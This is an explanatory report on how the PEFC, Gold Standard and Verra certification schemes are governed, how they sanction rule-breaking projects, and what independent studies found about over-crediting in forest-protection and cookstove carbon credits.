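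One Canadian logging licence can cover more land than all of Belgium's 262,000 PEFC-certified hectares, so PEFC's larger area does not show that most firms prefer it. The larger area also does not show that firms choose PEFC because it is lax, since a small owner may have no affordable alternative. Owners who hold both certificates have to meet the stricter standard anyway, so the second label mainly helps them reach more customers. In the United Kingdom, which has a shared woodland standard, a second certificate requires little change in the forest.

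### Criticism, complaints and suspension

Environmental groups' main objection to PEFC is that the forest industry has too much control over it. WWF (2015) assessed PEFC against a long checklist, which includes whether economic, social and environmental interests have equal power in a scheme's highest decision-making body. PEFC's voting rules do not guarantee this. However, WWF is not neutral, as it is one of FSC's largest members, and parts of the checklist favour FSC's design. For example, one criterion is whether an accreditation body belonging to the ISEAL Alliance supervises the certifiers. PEFC uses general accreditation bodies, so it does not meet this criterion, however well those bodies supervise certifiers.

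PEFC defends national standards as better suited to each country's forests, laws and ownership patterns. It also argues that it separates standard-setting, certification and accreditation more clearly than any other global forest scheme. This second claim has some merit, since ASI began as a subsidiary of FSC. But separating the three jobs does not resolve the complaint about who writes the rules.

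Endorsement by PEFC can miss weaknesses in a scheme, as in Malaysia. The Malaysian scheme, which covers 5.9 million hectares, was the first tropical one in the Asia-Pacific region to gain PEFC's endorsement. In February 2025 PEFC sent a delegation to examine how the scheme worked in practice, with observers from the committee that assesses timber labels for the Dutch government. Indigenous communities gave their views. An independent consultant recommended clearer maps, better handling of complaints, stronger auditing and improvements to how companies obtain Indigenous people's free, prior and informed consent, meaning their agreement before work begins on their land. The Malaysian body has included these recommendations in its review of the scheme, and PEFC planned more work there in 2026.

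PEFC leaves most complaints to its national members. A village that objects to a certified logging company may therefore have to take its case to the organisation that runs and promotes the national scheme.

PEFC's own sanctions apply to national schemes. If a scheme misses a deadline for its review, PEFC sends a reminder and then a warning, and suspension follows automatically. During a suspension, PEFC recognises existing certificates but not new ones. It stops recognising existing certificates only after termination. *PEFC lifts Swiss suspension but tells Austrians to make changes*, an article in the trade magazine TTJ, describes an earlier use of these powers. PEFC's board restored the Swiss scheme and gave the Austrian one until the end of November to amend its rules. After that date, Austria could issue no new certificates until it regained full endorsement, but existing ones stayed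 valid.

A suspension like this pressures a national body to fix its rules but does little to punish a particular company, whereas FSC can expel one. Both APP and HS Timber (formerly Schweighofer), which FSC expelled, are voting members of PEFC. Membership gives them a say in PEFC's rules but does not certify any of their forests.

At the 2024 Assembly, PEFC's chief executive, Michael Berger, told members that PEFC had changed little in 25 years and that its standards were outdated. He cited the fall of the video rental chain Blockbuster as a warning. In 2025 PEFC launched a programme for working with Indigenous peoples and began early talks on a larger change, under which its assessments would give less weight to whether a scheme has the required rules and more to the condition of forests and the effects on rural communities.

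## Gold Standard and Verra: who founded them and who writes their rules

FSC and PEFC label wood, which a buyer can see and measure. In many carbon projects, nobody can directly measure the tonne of carbon dioxide a credit represents, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. The rules for estimating this difference determine how many credits a developer can sell. Neither side of the sale has much reason to question a generous estimate, since the developer gets more credits and the buyer pays less for each one.

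### How a cookstove project earns credits

Suppose a developer plans to give efficient wood stoves to 1,000 households that cook over open fires. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are roughly those that Gold Standard and Verra both follow.

1. The developer chooses a methodology that the standard-setter accepts. A methodology is a set of instructions for one type of project, including what to measure and which formulas to use.
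2. The developer estimates the baseline, meaning the emissions without the project. Each household burns four tonnes of wood a year. Half of this comes from trees that grow back and reabsorb the carbon, so only the other two tonnes count. At about 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, the baseline is 3.5 tonnes per household.
3. The developer writes a project document with the baseline and a monitoring plan. It must also argue that the project is "additional", meaning that it would not go ahead without income from credits.
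4. An outside auditor, hired by the developer, checks the plan. This step is called validation. The standard-setter can then register the project.
5. A year later the developer surveys a sample of households. The new stoves have halved wood use, but only 80% of households still cook on them.
6. An auditor checks the survey and the calculation, which is called verification.
7. The standard-setter issues 1,400 credits, because 800 stoves have each saved 1.75 tonnes. The credits appear in the developer's account on a public registry.
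8. A company buys the credits and retires them, which lets it count them against its own emissions and prevents anyone from selling them again.

Small errors in the inputs can have a large effect on the number of credits.

| What the developer reports | Wood burned per household before the project | Stoves in use | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 4 tonnes | 80% | 1,400 |
| Every stove in use | 4 tonnes | 100% | 1,750 |
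| Too much wood in the baseline | 5 tonnes | 80% | 2,100 |
| Both errors | 5 tonnes | 100% | 2,625 |

If a new stove halves a family's wood use, overstating the original use by a quarter produces 50% too many credits, because the whole error is added to the saving. An auditor can count the stoves but can't observe how much wood the family burned before the project began.

### Gold Standard's founders and its NGO supporters

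WWF and other international NGOs established Gold Standard in 2003, according to ANSI's *About Gold Standard* (2015). At the time, the main carbon market was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme under which companies in rich countries paid for projects in poorer ones. The NGOs wanted a best-practice standard so that CDM projects would benefit local people as well as cut emissions.

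Businesses took part in drafting the Gold Standard. WWF consulted firms that traded carbon credits, and renewable energy developers sat with NGO members and academics on the advisory board that approved a draft for outside consultation in November 2002. WWF then sent the draft to more than 700 people and organisations.

The founders limited the original standard to renewable energy and energy efficiency, leaving out nuclear power and switching from one fossil fuel to another. Gold Standard later accepted tree planting, but it has not credited projects for protecting existing forests, which became a large and disputed part of Verra's work. Gold Standard therefore did not have to judge how much forest people would otherwise have cleared, but forest communities had to look elsewhere for carbon finance.

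Gold Standard widened its scope again in 2025. In July it published requirements for engineered carbon removal, which SDG News' *UN's Gold Standard Publishes Engineered Carbon Removal Guidelines to Accelerate High-Integrity Projects* (2025) describes as a major expansion. Every such project must contribute to at least three of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Later that year, Gold Standard consulted on a methodology for closing coal-fired power stations early and building renewable ones at the same time (Gold Standard, *Joined up sustainable transition (JUST)*, 2025).

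NGOs that endorse Gold Standard can join its network of NGO Supporters, which had more than 80 members in 2015. According to an older description by Offset Guide, a reference site on carbon credits, the supporters approved major rule changes, such as which types of project were eligible, but the board decided whether a change needed the support of a majority of them.

By 2021 the supporters' formal role in certifying projects was to comment, which could delay a project but not block it. Under Gold Standard's *Validation/Verification Body Requirements* (2021), once an auditor had approved a project, a separate company called SustainCERT had at least one expert review it, and NGO supporters and a technical committee could also comment. SustainCERT had to deal with their comments before it could certify the project. If an NGO complained that the cookstove survey had covered only villages near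 the main road, for example, SustainCERT had to respond. If the two could not agree, the technical committee decided what to do about the complaint.

Gold Standard changed this process in December 2024. Its answers to developers' questions explain that the auditor now makes the certification decision. An expert assigned by Gold Standard still reviews the auditor's work, and anyone can comment on the project for two weeks. The comments go to the developer and the auditor. SustainCERT stopped taking new certification reviews and has since become an approved auditor under the new system.

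FSC also leaves certification decisions to its certifiers, so the new arrangement is not unusual. Gold Standard adopted it to make certification more efficient, when developers were complaining about delays, and has promised to supervise auditors more closely. The drawback is that a company hired by the developer now makes a decision that a company appointed by Gold Standard used to make.

### Who writes Gold Standard's rules

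Gold Standard's board looks after finances and strategy. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, draft the rules with guidance from a technical committee. A panel of independent experts approves them, and working groups of specialists advise on particular types of project, according to Gold Standard's description of its governance. The names of these bodies have changed several times. Under Gold Standard's earlier *Terms of Reference TGC*, technical committee members represented different groups with a stake in the standard but served as individuals, for nine years at most.

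Offset Guide described the NGOs that founded Gold Standard as having a say over major rule changes. A help page that Gold Standard updated in October 2025 describes the NGO network's role as "advocacy and regional support". The founding NGOs seem to have lost their say over these changes to technical experts.

Outsiders can still comment on draft rules, but the secretariat decides what is open to discussion. In October 2025 it consulted on changes to align the standard with the Paris Agreement. Gold Standard's *GS4GG Paris Alignment* (2025) told participants that the core requirements were "not subject to revision" and asked them to focus on making the documents clearer and easier to use. Gold Standard had some reason for this, since it considers the requirements necessary to comply with the agreement, but an NGO that thought them too weak had no opportunity to say so in that consultation.

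Gold Standard's rules may change further. Under its *Standards Workplan 2026*, the secretariat is due to review the main requirements throughout the year, including those on how developers must consult local people.

### Verra's mixed origins

Verra began as the Voluntary Carbon Standard. Its four founders published the first version in March 2006, according to Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits*. Three of the founders, including the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), mainly represent or bring together businesses, but the fourth, The Climate Group, does not, so Verra was only partly founded by industry.

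Mark Kenber, who worked at The Climate Group, had also helped to set up Gold Standard. In Verra's history of its early years, he recalls asking environmental groups, academics and industry whether they wanted common rules for the voluntary market. He then approached IETA for the views of companies likely to buy credits. IETA chose Edwin Aalders, a forester who had helped to set up FSC, to run the project.

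*Verified Carbon Standard*, an encyclopedia article, gives investors a larger role. It reports that two firms, Climate Wedge and Cheyne Capital, handed over version 1.0 of the standard and provided the first money to develop it further. The two accounts are compatible, because Kenber's consultation mostly concerns the later drafting. But the encyclopedia account makes the standard's origins look more commercial.

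Kenber wanted a standard as rigorous as the CDM but much less bureaucratic. To stop either business or NGOs from dominating, the steering committee limited each sector to 25% of the seats and required a two-thirds majority for decisions, so two sectors with a quarter of the seats each could block a proposal together, but neither could alone.

A formal organisation with a board replaced the committee in 2007. Kenber joined the board with Marc Stuart and Ken Newcombe, who had both developed or financed carbon projects. Stuart recalls that everyone involved expected governments to make the standard unnecessary within 10 or 20 years. Instead, the organisation grew and renamed itself Verra in 2018. Verra says its main programme, now called the Verified Carbon Standard, has issued more than 1.3 billion credits.

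### A board without members

Kenber says the limits on each sector and the two-thirds rule carried over to the board. Neither appears in Verra's bylaws of March 2024 (Verra, 2024), so if the board still follows them, it does so by choice.

Under its bylaws, Verra has no members. The board has between three and 15 directors, who elect their own successors. A meeting is valid if more than half the directors attend, and most decisions need only a majority of those present. On a full board of 15, five directors could therefore take a decision at a meeting of eight. Some matters, such as removing a director or filling a vacancy, require a two-thirds majority.

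No timber company or campaign group could take over this board by signing up new members, a risk that FSC's chambers exist to prevent. However, outsiders also cannot vote out directors who have become too close to the industry. The board must review its mix of skills and backgrounds each year, and each director must leave for at least two years after three consecutive three-year terms.

Three directors joined Verra's board in 2026 (Verra, 2026). Derek Walker used to hold senior posts at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American NGO. El Hadji Mbaye Diagne has negotiated for Senegal at UN climate talks and chaired the board that ran the CDM. Jennifer Park is a partner at ALTÉRRA, a climate investment fund in Abu Dhabi. None of the three answers to a constituency the way FSC's board members answer to a chamber.

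David Antonioli, Verra's long-serving chief executive, left in 2023, and Mandy Rambharos held the post by late 2025. Antonioli now sits on the advisory group for the Verified Carbon Standard.

That group is one of the main channels through which outsiders advise Verra. It had 25 members in 2025, according to Verra's *Advisory Groups and Committees*. Three came from large conservation organisations (The Nature Conservancy, Conservation International and the Wildlife Conservation Society). Most of the others worked for businesses, including project developers, banks, auditors, and companies such as Netflix and Meta. Verra's management can choose who sits on its advisory committees, which cannot take decisions for Verra under its bylaws.

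NGOs can also comment in public consultations, file grievances and propose methodologies. They have more influence in one of Verra's smaller programmes, the Climate, Community & Biodiversity Standards, whose steering committee includes several conservation groups. But none of these channels lets campaigners stop a project. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, has opposed a carbon project in Kenya, but its *Controversial carbon credits scheme in Kenya re-certified by Verra* reports that Verra has now re-certified the project for the second time.

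### Methodologies from outside, and the new forest rules

In its early years Verra chose not to write its own methodologies. Anyone, including companies, NGOs and government agencies, could propose one, and Verra paid the developer a royalty if it approved the proposal. Verra's staff reviewed each draft, an outside auditor assessed it, and the public could comment. After the staff considered the comments, Verra approved the methodology, rejected it or put it on hold.

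This let Verra draw on expertise it lacked and made new types of project possible quickly. It also let people who hoped to sell credits help write the formulas for counting them. A royalty gives the writer another reason to want many developers to use the methodology. Review by auditors is a weak safeguard, because auditors also earn more if more projects go ahead.

Outsiders could have a lot of influence on the standard, as they did over forests. An early draft left forests out, partly because they can burn down and release the carbon they store. Toby Janson-Smith, who ran another standard for land projects, thought this would cut off money that tropical forests badly needed. In 2006 he persuaded leading forest scientists to help him argue for including them. They proposed a shared reserve of credits, called a buffer pool. Each forest project contributes some of its credits, depending on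 its risk, and if a fire destroys a forest, Verra cancels credits from the pool to make up for the loss. The Nature Conservancy and Conservation International backed the proposal, and the board voted to include forests and farming.

The NGOs had no votes on that board, but their evidence and experience were enough to influence it. They also had a stake in the outcome, since both had been testing ways to finance forest protection. NGOs later wrote methodologies themselves. With support from a World Bank fund, three Brazilian NGOs and a Brazilian state government developed VM0015, a widely used forest methodology that Verra approved in 2012.

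The buffer pool covers trees that die later, but it does not correct a baseline that exaggerates how many trees people would otherwise have cut down. Newcombe was initially wary of crediting forest protection because he had seen governments "manipulate their baselines" when he worked at the World Bank.

Under the older forest methodologies, a developer typically estimated future deforestation by choosing a comparison area and a model. Choosing an area where people were clearing forest unusually fast would make its project look more effective. Verra began working on a replacement in 2019 and published it in November 2023. Under the new methodology, the baseline starts from deforestation data for a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, and each project receives a share according to the risk to its forest, so the developer no longer chooses the comparison. The data and the allocation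 can still be wrong, and Verra now bears more of the responsibility if they are.

### What happens when a project breaks the rules

Gold Standard and Verra can suspend a project, act against the developer's account and stop an auditor from working under their standard. They can also deal with credits they should not have issued, but this is harder than removing a label from a wood product, because a buyer may already have retired the credits. Verra therefore asks the developer to compensate, usually by giving up an equal number of other credits, which Verra then cancels.

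SustainCERT's *Are there consequences for malfeasance related to on-site inspections and remote audits?* explains that Gold Standard can retract issued credits and blacklist companies for fraud. Its best-known recent intervention was a response to government policy rather than misconduct by a developer. In 2023 Zimbabwe announced that it would take half the revenue from carbon credits produced in the country. In July, Gold Standard temporarily stopped issuing new credits from all its projects there, as The Star's *Gold Standard pauses issuance of CO2 credits from Zimbabwe* (2023) reported. eBusiness Weekly put the number of projects at about 20.

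The pause took effect immediately and showed how much power comes with controlling the issuance of credits. Even a developer with working stoves and an excellent audit could not receive new credits. But the case provides little evidence of how firmly Gold Standard treats a developer that has inflated its figures.

Verra has had several such cases. The largest test of its sanctions involved 37 projects in China that claimed to cut methane from rice fields by changing how farmers managed water. The projects used a CDM methodology that Verra barred in March 2023. In August 2024 Verra rejected all 37 after a review that included satellite or other remote-sensing data. It found that developers had overstated the area of the fields, wrongly classed projects as small and failed to show that the projects were additional. It also found too little evidence of what farmers had done before and after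 the projects began.

Twenty-five of the projects had already received 4.56 million credits. By January 2025 Verra had obtained compensation for only 480,000 of them, about a tenth, according to its *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025). Verra suspended the account of one developer, Search CO2 (Shanghai), which owed 2.22 million credits. Another developer, Hefei Luyu, owed 1.86 million but had never held a Verra account. Shell's Chinese energy business had represented Hefei Luyu's projects on the registry until the two companies ended their agreement in September 2024. Verra could ban Hefei Luyu from registering new projects, but the developer had no active projects left to suspend.

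Four auditors had approved the rice projects. Verra gave them 15 days to produce a plan to prevent the same mistakes, found their responses inadequate, and suspended them in March 2025. Under Verra's *Suspension of VVBs Involved in Rice Cultivation Projects in China*, three of the auditors could no longer check any farming or forestry projects for Verra, while the suspension of the fourth, TÜV Nord Cert, covered only projects in China. Other developers who had hired these auditors had to find new ones and repeat the work. A TÜV Nord Cert employee is on the 2025 list of the advisory group for the Verified Carbon Standard.

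Verra has since written a stricter rice methodology of its own. In October 2026, Verra approved the first credits under this methodology, for a project in India, according to Food Online's *Verra Approves First Credits Under Rice Methodology*.

### C-Quest Capital and the limits of an audit

The case of C-Quest Capital, an American developer of cookstove projects, went better for Verra in that the company cooperated. In June 2024 C-Quest's new managers reported to US authorities and Verra that the company had received millions too many credits. They blamed wrongdoing by its former chief executive, Ken Newcombe, who had served on Verra's board from the beginning until he resigned at the end of 2023. Verra suspended the projects while it investigated, and its *C-Quest Capital Statement* treated the claims as unproven allegations.

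In October 2024 Verra announced the results for 22 of the 26 projects. They had received about 15.8 million credits, and Verra judged that 5,004,915 of these, nearly a third, were excessive. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two thirds of the excess. The larger one had claimed 4.44 million tonnes of savings, which Verra cut to 2.41 million. In some other projects the error was only about 1%.

C-Quest Capital gave up the full five million credits. It had planned to take them from credits it still held, so that its customers would not lose any. By then US authorities had also charged former executives with fraud, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra cancels 5 mln over-issued credits from CQC projects following investigation* (2024).

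Auditors had checked these projects before Verra issued any credits, yet the warning came from inside the company. If the new managers had kept quiet, Verra might have taken much longer to find the problem. The case also shows why it matters who sits on the board, since a director had an interest in the general rules and in a growing market even if he never intervened on behalf of his own company's stoves.

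Verra now requires directors to disclose conflicts of interest at every board meeting and to withdraw from discussions where appropriate. Verra's *Board of Directors* states that directors also may not advocate for any particular project. The board had begun reviewing its conflict-of-interest policy before it learned of the allegations. In 2024 Verra also created one post to oversee auditors' performance and another to check whether its own staff follow its rules.

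Problems with older projects continued after these changes. In December 2025 Verra rejected four forestry and land-use projects in China because the projects' auditors could not confirm that government approval documents were genuine (Verra, 2025). The projects had received 4.42 million credits, and buyers had already retired 3.1 million of them. Verra asked the developer to replace all 4.42 million and began reviewing 35 more projects over similar doubts. It also planned to examine another ten, which had received 7.1 million credits and then withdrawn from its registry.

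## How Verra and Gold Standard credits held up when tested

Verra rejected the Chinese rice projects because their developers had broken its rules. But a project can follow the rules, pass its audit and still earn far too many credits if its methodology allows an unrealistic baseline. Researchers check for this by measuring what happened after a project began. Most of the tests relevant to Verra and Gold Standard cover tropical forest protection, which Verra credits and Gold Standard does not, and the distribution of efficient cookstoves, which both credit.

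### From hectares to credits

Forest-protection projects in the carbon market are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Once a project has run for a few years, researchers can check its baseline against how much forest people cleared in similar places without a project.

Suppose a project's baseline assumes that people would clear 1,000 hectares a year. Once the project starts, they clear 200, so the developer claims to have saved 800. In similar forests without a project, people cleared the equivalent of 300 hectares. The project therefore saved 100 hectares, which justifies 12.5% of its credits. The amount of carbon in each hectare does not affect this percentage, because it multiplies both the claimed and the real saving.

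The result depends heavily on the comparison area. If people had cleared 400 hectares there instead of 300, the real saving would double to 200 hectares and the justified share would rise to 25%.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared each project it studied with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose combined deforestation closely matched the project's before the project began. If the project then lost less forest than the mix, the difference was the estimated saving.

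In Peru, for example, the projects' baselines predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year, and the researchers estimated that the projects saved 686. If the projects had lost no forest, they would have claimed the full 3,661 hectares, and 19% of their credits would be justified. If they had lost 1,000 hectares a year, they would have claimed 2,661, and the share would be 26%. A different technique for choosing comparison areas raised the estimated saving to 1,269 hectares, which nearly doubles both percentages but still leaves more than half of the credits unjustified in either case.

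### The 2023 investigation and the study behind it

West and colleagues examined 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. Some projects had several separate areas, so there were 31 sites in total. The researchers dropped five that lacked a good comparison. Only six of the remaining 26 had significantly less deforestation than their synthetic controls: four in Peru, one in Colombia and one in Cambodia.

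Eighteen projects had published enough information about their baselines to allow an estimate of how many credits were justified. They were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but based on the comparison areas, only 5.5 million, or 6.2%, were justified. By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, almost three times the justified number.

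*Science* published the study in August 2023. An earlier version had already been one basis for an investigation that the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the non-profit newsroom SourceMaterial published that January, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). The journalists reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were "worthless", according to Carbon Brief's *Cropped 25 January 2023* (2023). They also drew on a 2022 University of Cambridge analysis, which found that Verra's projects had overstated the threat to their forests by about 400% on average, according to the News Media Association's *Carbon Offsetting*. The Guardian also found evidence of forced evictions at a flagship project in Peru.

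It is fair to call a credit "worthless" if it represents no reduction, because a company that uses it to offset a tonne of emissions has offset nothing. But the word does not fit the projects, some of which had slowed deforestation. The headline also applied it to all of Verra's rainforest credits, although the researchers had tested only some of the projects.

Verra rejected the findings within two weeks. In *Patently Unreliable* (2023), it accused the Guardian of numerous inaccuracies and published a review of the article and the three studies behind it. When the *Science* paper came out, Verra's website carried a further critique, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, which objected, among other things, that the researchers had covered at most 26 of the 93 forest projects then on Verra's registry. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), a rebuttal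 by another group of researchers, disputed the forest data and the choice of comparison areas.

### Why a good project can sell bad credits

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022), an earlier study by Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, seemed to give Verra some support. It matched satellite pixels, each about 30 metres across, from inside 40 Verra projects with pixels elsewhere in the same country that had similar terrain and were a similar distance from towns and recent clearings. In the projects' first five years, deforestation was 47% lower inside them than in the matched pixels, and 34 of the 40 projects lost less forest than their comparison pixels.

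This is compatible with severe over-crediting. If people would have cleared 1% of a forest without a project but clear only 0.5% with it, the project has halved deforestation. But if its baseline predicted a loss of 5%, it has claimed a saving of 4.5%, and only a ninth of its credits are justified. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that the 40 projects saved only about 67,000 hectares over five years, or 0.8% of their combined area. Seven projects in countries with high deforestation accounted for 74% of the savings, although they had only about a fifth of the land.

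The two research teams' results are also closer than they look. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues converted both sets of results into the share of credits backed by real emission reductions. For the 26 projects both teams had studied, West's method gave 10.5% and Guizar-Coutiño's gave 18.5%. Even at the higher figure, a buyer would have had to pay for more than five credits to get one tonne of real reductions. The methods agreed only moderately about which projects performed well, so an estimate for a single project is less reliable than the average.

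More recent studies have used larger samples. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built synthetic controls for 52 Verra projects, counted as 66 units because some had several parts. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, reports that 21 units had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. At one site in the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation fell by up to 99%, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*, while most Colombian projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate.

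*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues including West and Guizar-Coutiño, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It concluded that most projects had reduced deforestation, but that together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evidence justified. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that four in five projects protected forest and attributes much of the over-crediting to nine projects that had issued many credits.

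| Study | Verra projects in the estimate | Share justified |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6% of the credits expected by 2020 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, converted by Probst and colleagues | 35 | 42% of credits |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 13% of tradable credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% of claimed avoided deforestation |

These four tests are not independent, because their projects overlap and Swinfield's team reused earlier evaluations. Their percentages also have different denominators. Still, Tang's team worked separately from West's and reached a similar conclusion with more than twice as many projects, which largely answers the complaint about sample size.

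Swinfield and colleagues also examined the objection to the forest data and found that the choice of forest map did not explain the gap between projects' claims and evaluators' measurements. The main causes were the models developers used and a bias in the comparison areas they chose, which were often more exposed to deforestation than the project's own forest.

A harder objection to answer is that evaluators might miss local dangers that their data do not record. Two forests can look identical on a map even though the owner of one plans to clear it. If developers tend to choose forests facing such hidden threats, the evaluators' comparison areas are too safe and the projects deserve more credits. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested this idea and rejected it as an explanation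 for the gap. Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by "unobserved" variables* (2026) presents their paper as a response to industry criticism. Hidden differences can also make projects look more effective than they were. Many projects are in places where conservation groups had already worked for years, so some of the forest saved may be due to that earlier work and not to carbon credits.

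None of this proves that developers cheated. West and colleagues suggest that some baselines were dishonest but that others relied on alarming past trends that no longer applied. Developers also usually fixed baselines for ten years, even if conditions changed.

Verra's new forest methodology no longer lets developers choose the comparison area, which deals with the main fault that Swinfield's team identified. The team considers such changes essential but not enough, and wants certifiers to compare each project with real forests afterwards, as researchers do. A baseline for a whole province could still be wrong if, for example, the price of beef collapsed and farmers stopped clearing land. The studies above tested the older methodologies, so the new one's accuracy is still unknown.

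### Cookstoves: nine credits for every tonne

Researchers test stove credits differently. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries using better evidence for each number in the formula, rather than finding a comparison village for each project. They included only projects whose original calculations they could reproduce exactly, so the excess they found comes mostly from what the methodologies allowed and not from arithmetic mistakes.

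The projects had reported that 86% of households were using their new stoves and that these households cooked 98% of their meals on them. In independent field studies of similar projects, the figures were 58% and 52%. Many families keep the old fire going beside the new stove, which researchers call "stacking". The projects put the share of meals still cooked on the old stove at 2%, whereas the field studies put it at 68%. (Families can use both stoves for one meal.)

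The surveys help explain the difference. Under one of the UN's CDM methodologies, the standard survey asked only whether a household had used the new stove in the past week or month. If the household said yes, the project could earn credits as if the family had used the stove all the time for a year or two, with a deduction if the family said it also used the old one. The interviewer worked for the developer, and people tend to give visitors the answer they seem to want.

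Developers also exaggerated how much of the wood came from trees that would not grow back. On average, their figure was three times the best published estimate. All of these errors multiply. Take a project like the invented one in the previous section, which received 1,400 credits for 1,000 stoves:

| Correction, each added to those above | Credits |
|---|---|
| None: 80% of stoves in use, for every meal | 1,400 |
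| Only 58% of stoves are in use | 1,015 |
| Those households cook 52% of meals on them | 528 |
| The share of wood that does not grow back is a third of what the developer reported | 176 |

After three corrections, none extreme by the standards of the field studies, the project has eight times as many credits as it should. In the real sample, the standard-setters had issued 26.7 million credits for an estimated 2.9 million tonnes, or 9.2 times as many as they should have (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

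Gill-Wiehl and colleagues also broke down the results by methodology and fuel. A score of 1 would mean the number of credits was exactly right.

| Methodology | Fuel used in the new stove | Times over-credited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Standard, metered | Pellets | 1.5 | 0.6–2.4 |
| CDM, switch to renewable fuel | Ethanol | 5.4 | 3.2–7.6 |
| Gold Standard, main | Bottled gas | 5.9 | 0–16.3 |
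| Gold Standard, main | Charcoal | 8.6 | 4.5–12.8 |
| Gold Standard, main | Firewood | 8.9 | 0–26.9 |
| Gold Standard, simplified | Firewood | 19.8 | 2.5–37.2 |
| CDM, efficient stoves | Charcoal | 21.0 | 12.7–29.4 |
| CDM, efficient stoves | Firewood | 23.5 | 0–49.3 |

Gold Standard's main methodology requires the developer to visit a sample of homes for several days and weigh the fuel they burn. This captures the use of both stoves, although families may behave differently while someone is weighing their firewood. The simplified methodology omits these tests, and its score is more than twice as bad.

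The metered methodology, which Gold Standard introduced in 2021, tracks the fuel in every participating household through meters or sales records. It has by far the best score, but the evidence is thin. The score comes from three pellet projects that had not yet received any credits, so the researchers had to use some of the developers' forecasts. They also accepted these projects' stove-use figures without correction because they considered meters reliable. That assumption is reasonable, but the good score partly depends on it.

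### What the two standard-setters replied

Gold Standard called the research flawed and denied that it showed any actual overestimation. It argued that carbon projects may do better than the stove programmes in academic studies because developers pay for training and repairs. That support could well raise stove use, but it would have to nearly double the share of meals that families cook on the new stove to justify the reported figures. The evidence that it does so comes from the disputed surveys.

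Gold Standard also pointed out that experts disagree about how much firewood comes from trees that do not regrow. The developers' figures for this share are the largest single source of over-crediting in the study, inflating credits by a factor of about 1.7. If the sources of over-crediting multiply, accepting those figures would still leave the projects with roughly five times as many credits as they should have.

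Gold Standard's best argument is that if projects had received ten times too many credits, each stove would be saving only a few tenths of a tonne a year, which it finds implausible. Its projects typically claim 2.4 to 3.2 tonnes per stove per year, and it cites several studies with similar results. Some of these studies measured savings of over three tonnes per household, but another estimated 7.5 tonnes over five years, or 1.5 tonnes a year, well below Gold Standard's range. Several of the figures are also for stoves that work well and that families actually use. Berkouwer and Dean, whose earlier work Gold Standard cites in its defence, write in a later paper that improved-stove projects often produce disappointing results.

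Gold Standard had already tightened its methodologies in October 2021, capping some of the figures developers may enter. Most credits on the market came from older versions, so the study is a better guide to those credits than to the ones Gold Standard has issued since.

Verra objected in its *Statement on New Cookstoves Study* (2024) that the researchers had reviewed only Gold Standard and CDM methodologies. This is true, but Verra had allowed developers to use the CDM ones. Verra also said that it no longer registered projects that relied solely on the CDM methodology with the worst scores, and that it was developing a new one with direct measurement of stove use and fuel.

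Some people who work on stoves accepted much of the criticism but not the proposed remedy. Gill-Wiehl and Kammen want the carbon market to pay only for stoves clean enough to protect health, such as those that run on gas, electricity or ethanol. Poor rural families often cannot afford to keep buying these fuels. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues welcomed the scrutiny of stove credits but argued for including every household.

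### Is Gold Standard better, like for like?

The widest review does not settle how well Verra and Gold Standard credits held up, because most of what it covers belongs to neither organisation. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits, and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 11% for cookstoves, 25% for forest protection and 68% for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories. They found no statistically significant effect for wind power in China or forest management in the United States and counted the share as zero, which is a harsh way to treat an uncertain result. The wind and HFC-23 projects came under the UN's schemes, and the forest management projects followed a Californian protocol.

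Cookstoves allow a closer comparison. The CDM methodology for efficient stoves is the closest proxy for Verra in the data, though a rough one, because Gill-Wiehl's team sorted projects by methodology rather than by certifier. For every 100 credits, projects using Gold Standard's main methodology achieved about 11 tonnes of real reductions with firewood stoves and 12 with charcoal stoves. Projects using the CDM methodology achieved about four and five. Each Gold Standard credit therefore represented about two and a half times as much real reduction, although the uncertainty is large, especially for firewood.

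This advantage seems to come from weighing fuel in people's homes, because it disappears under Gold Standard's simplified methodology, where 100 credits represented about five real tonnes. Gold Standard was founded by a coalition of NGOs, but it still approved a methodology almost as weak as the CDM's.

Gold Standard avoided a scandal by leaving out forest protection, but this did not make the credits it did issue more accurate than Verra's forest credits. Between 6 and 42 of every 100 forest credits were justified, depending on the study and the method, and most estimates for large samples are between 9 and 25. For Gold Standard's ordinary stove credits, the figure is 11 or 12 of every 100, which is within that range.

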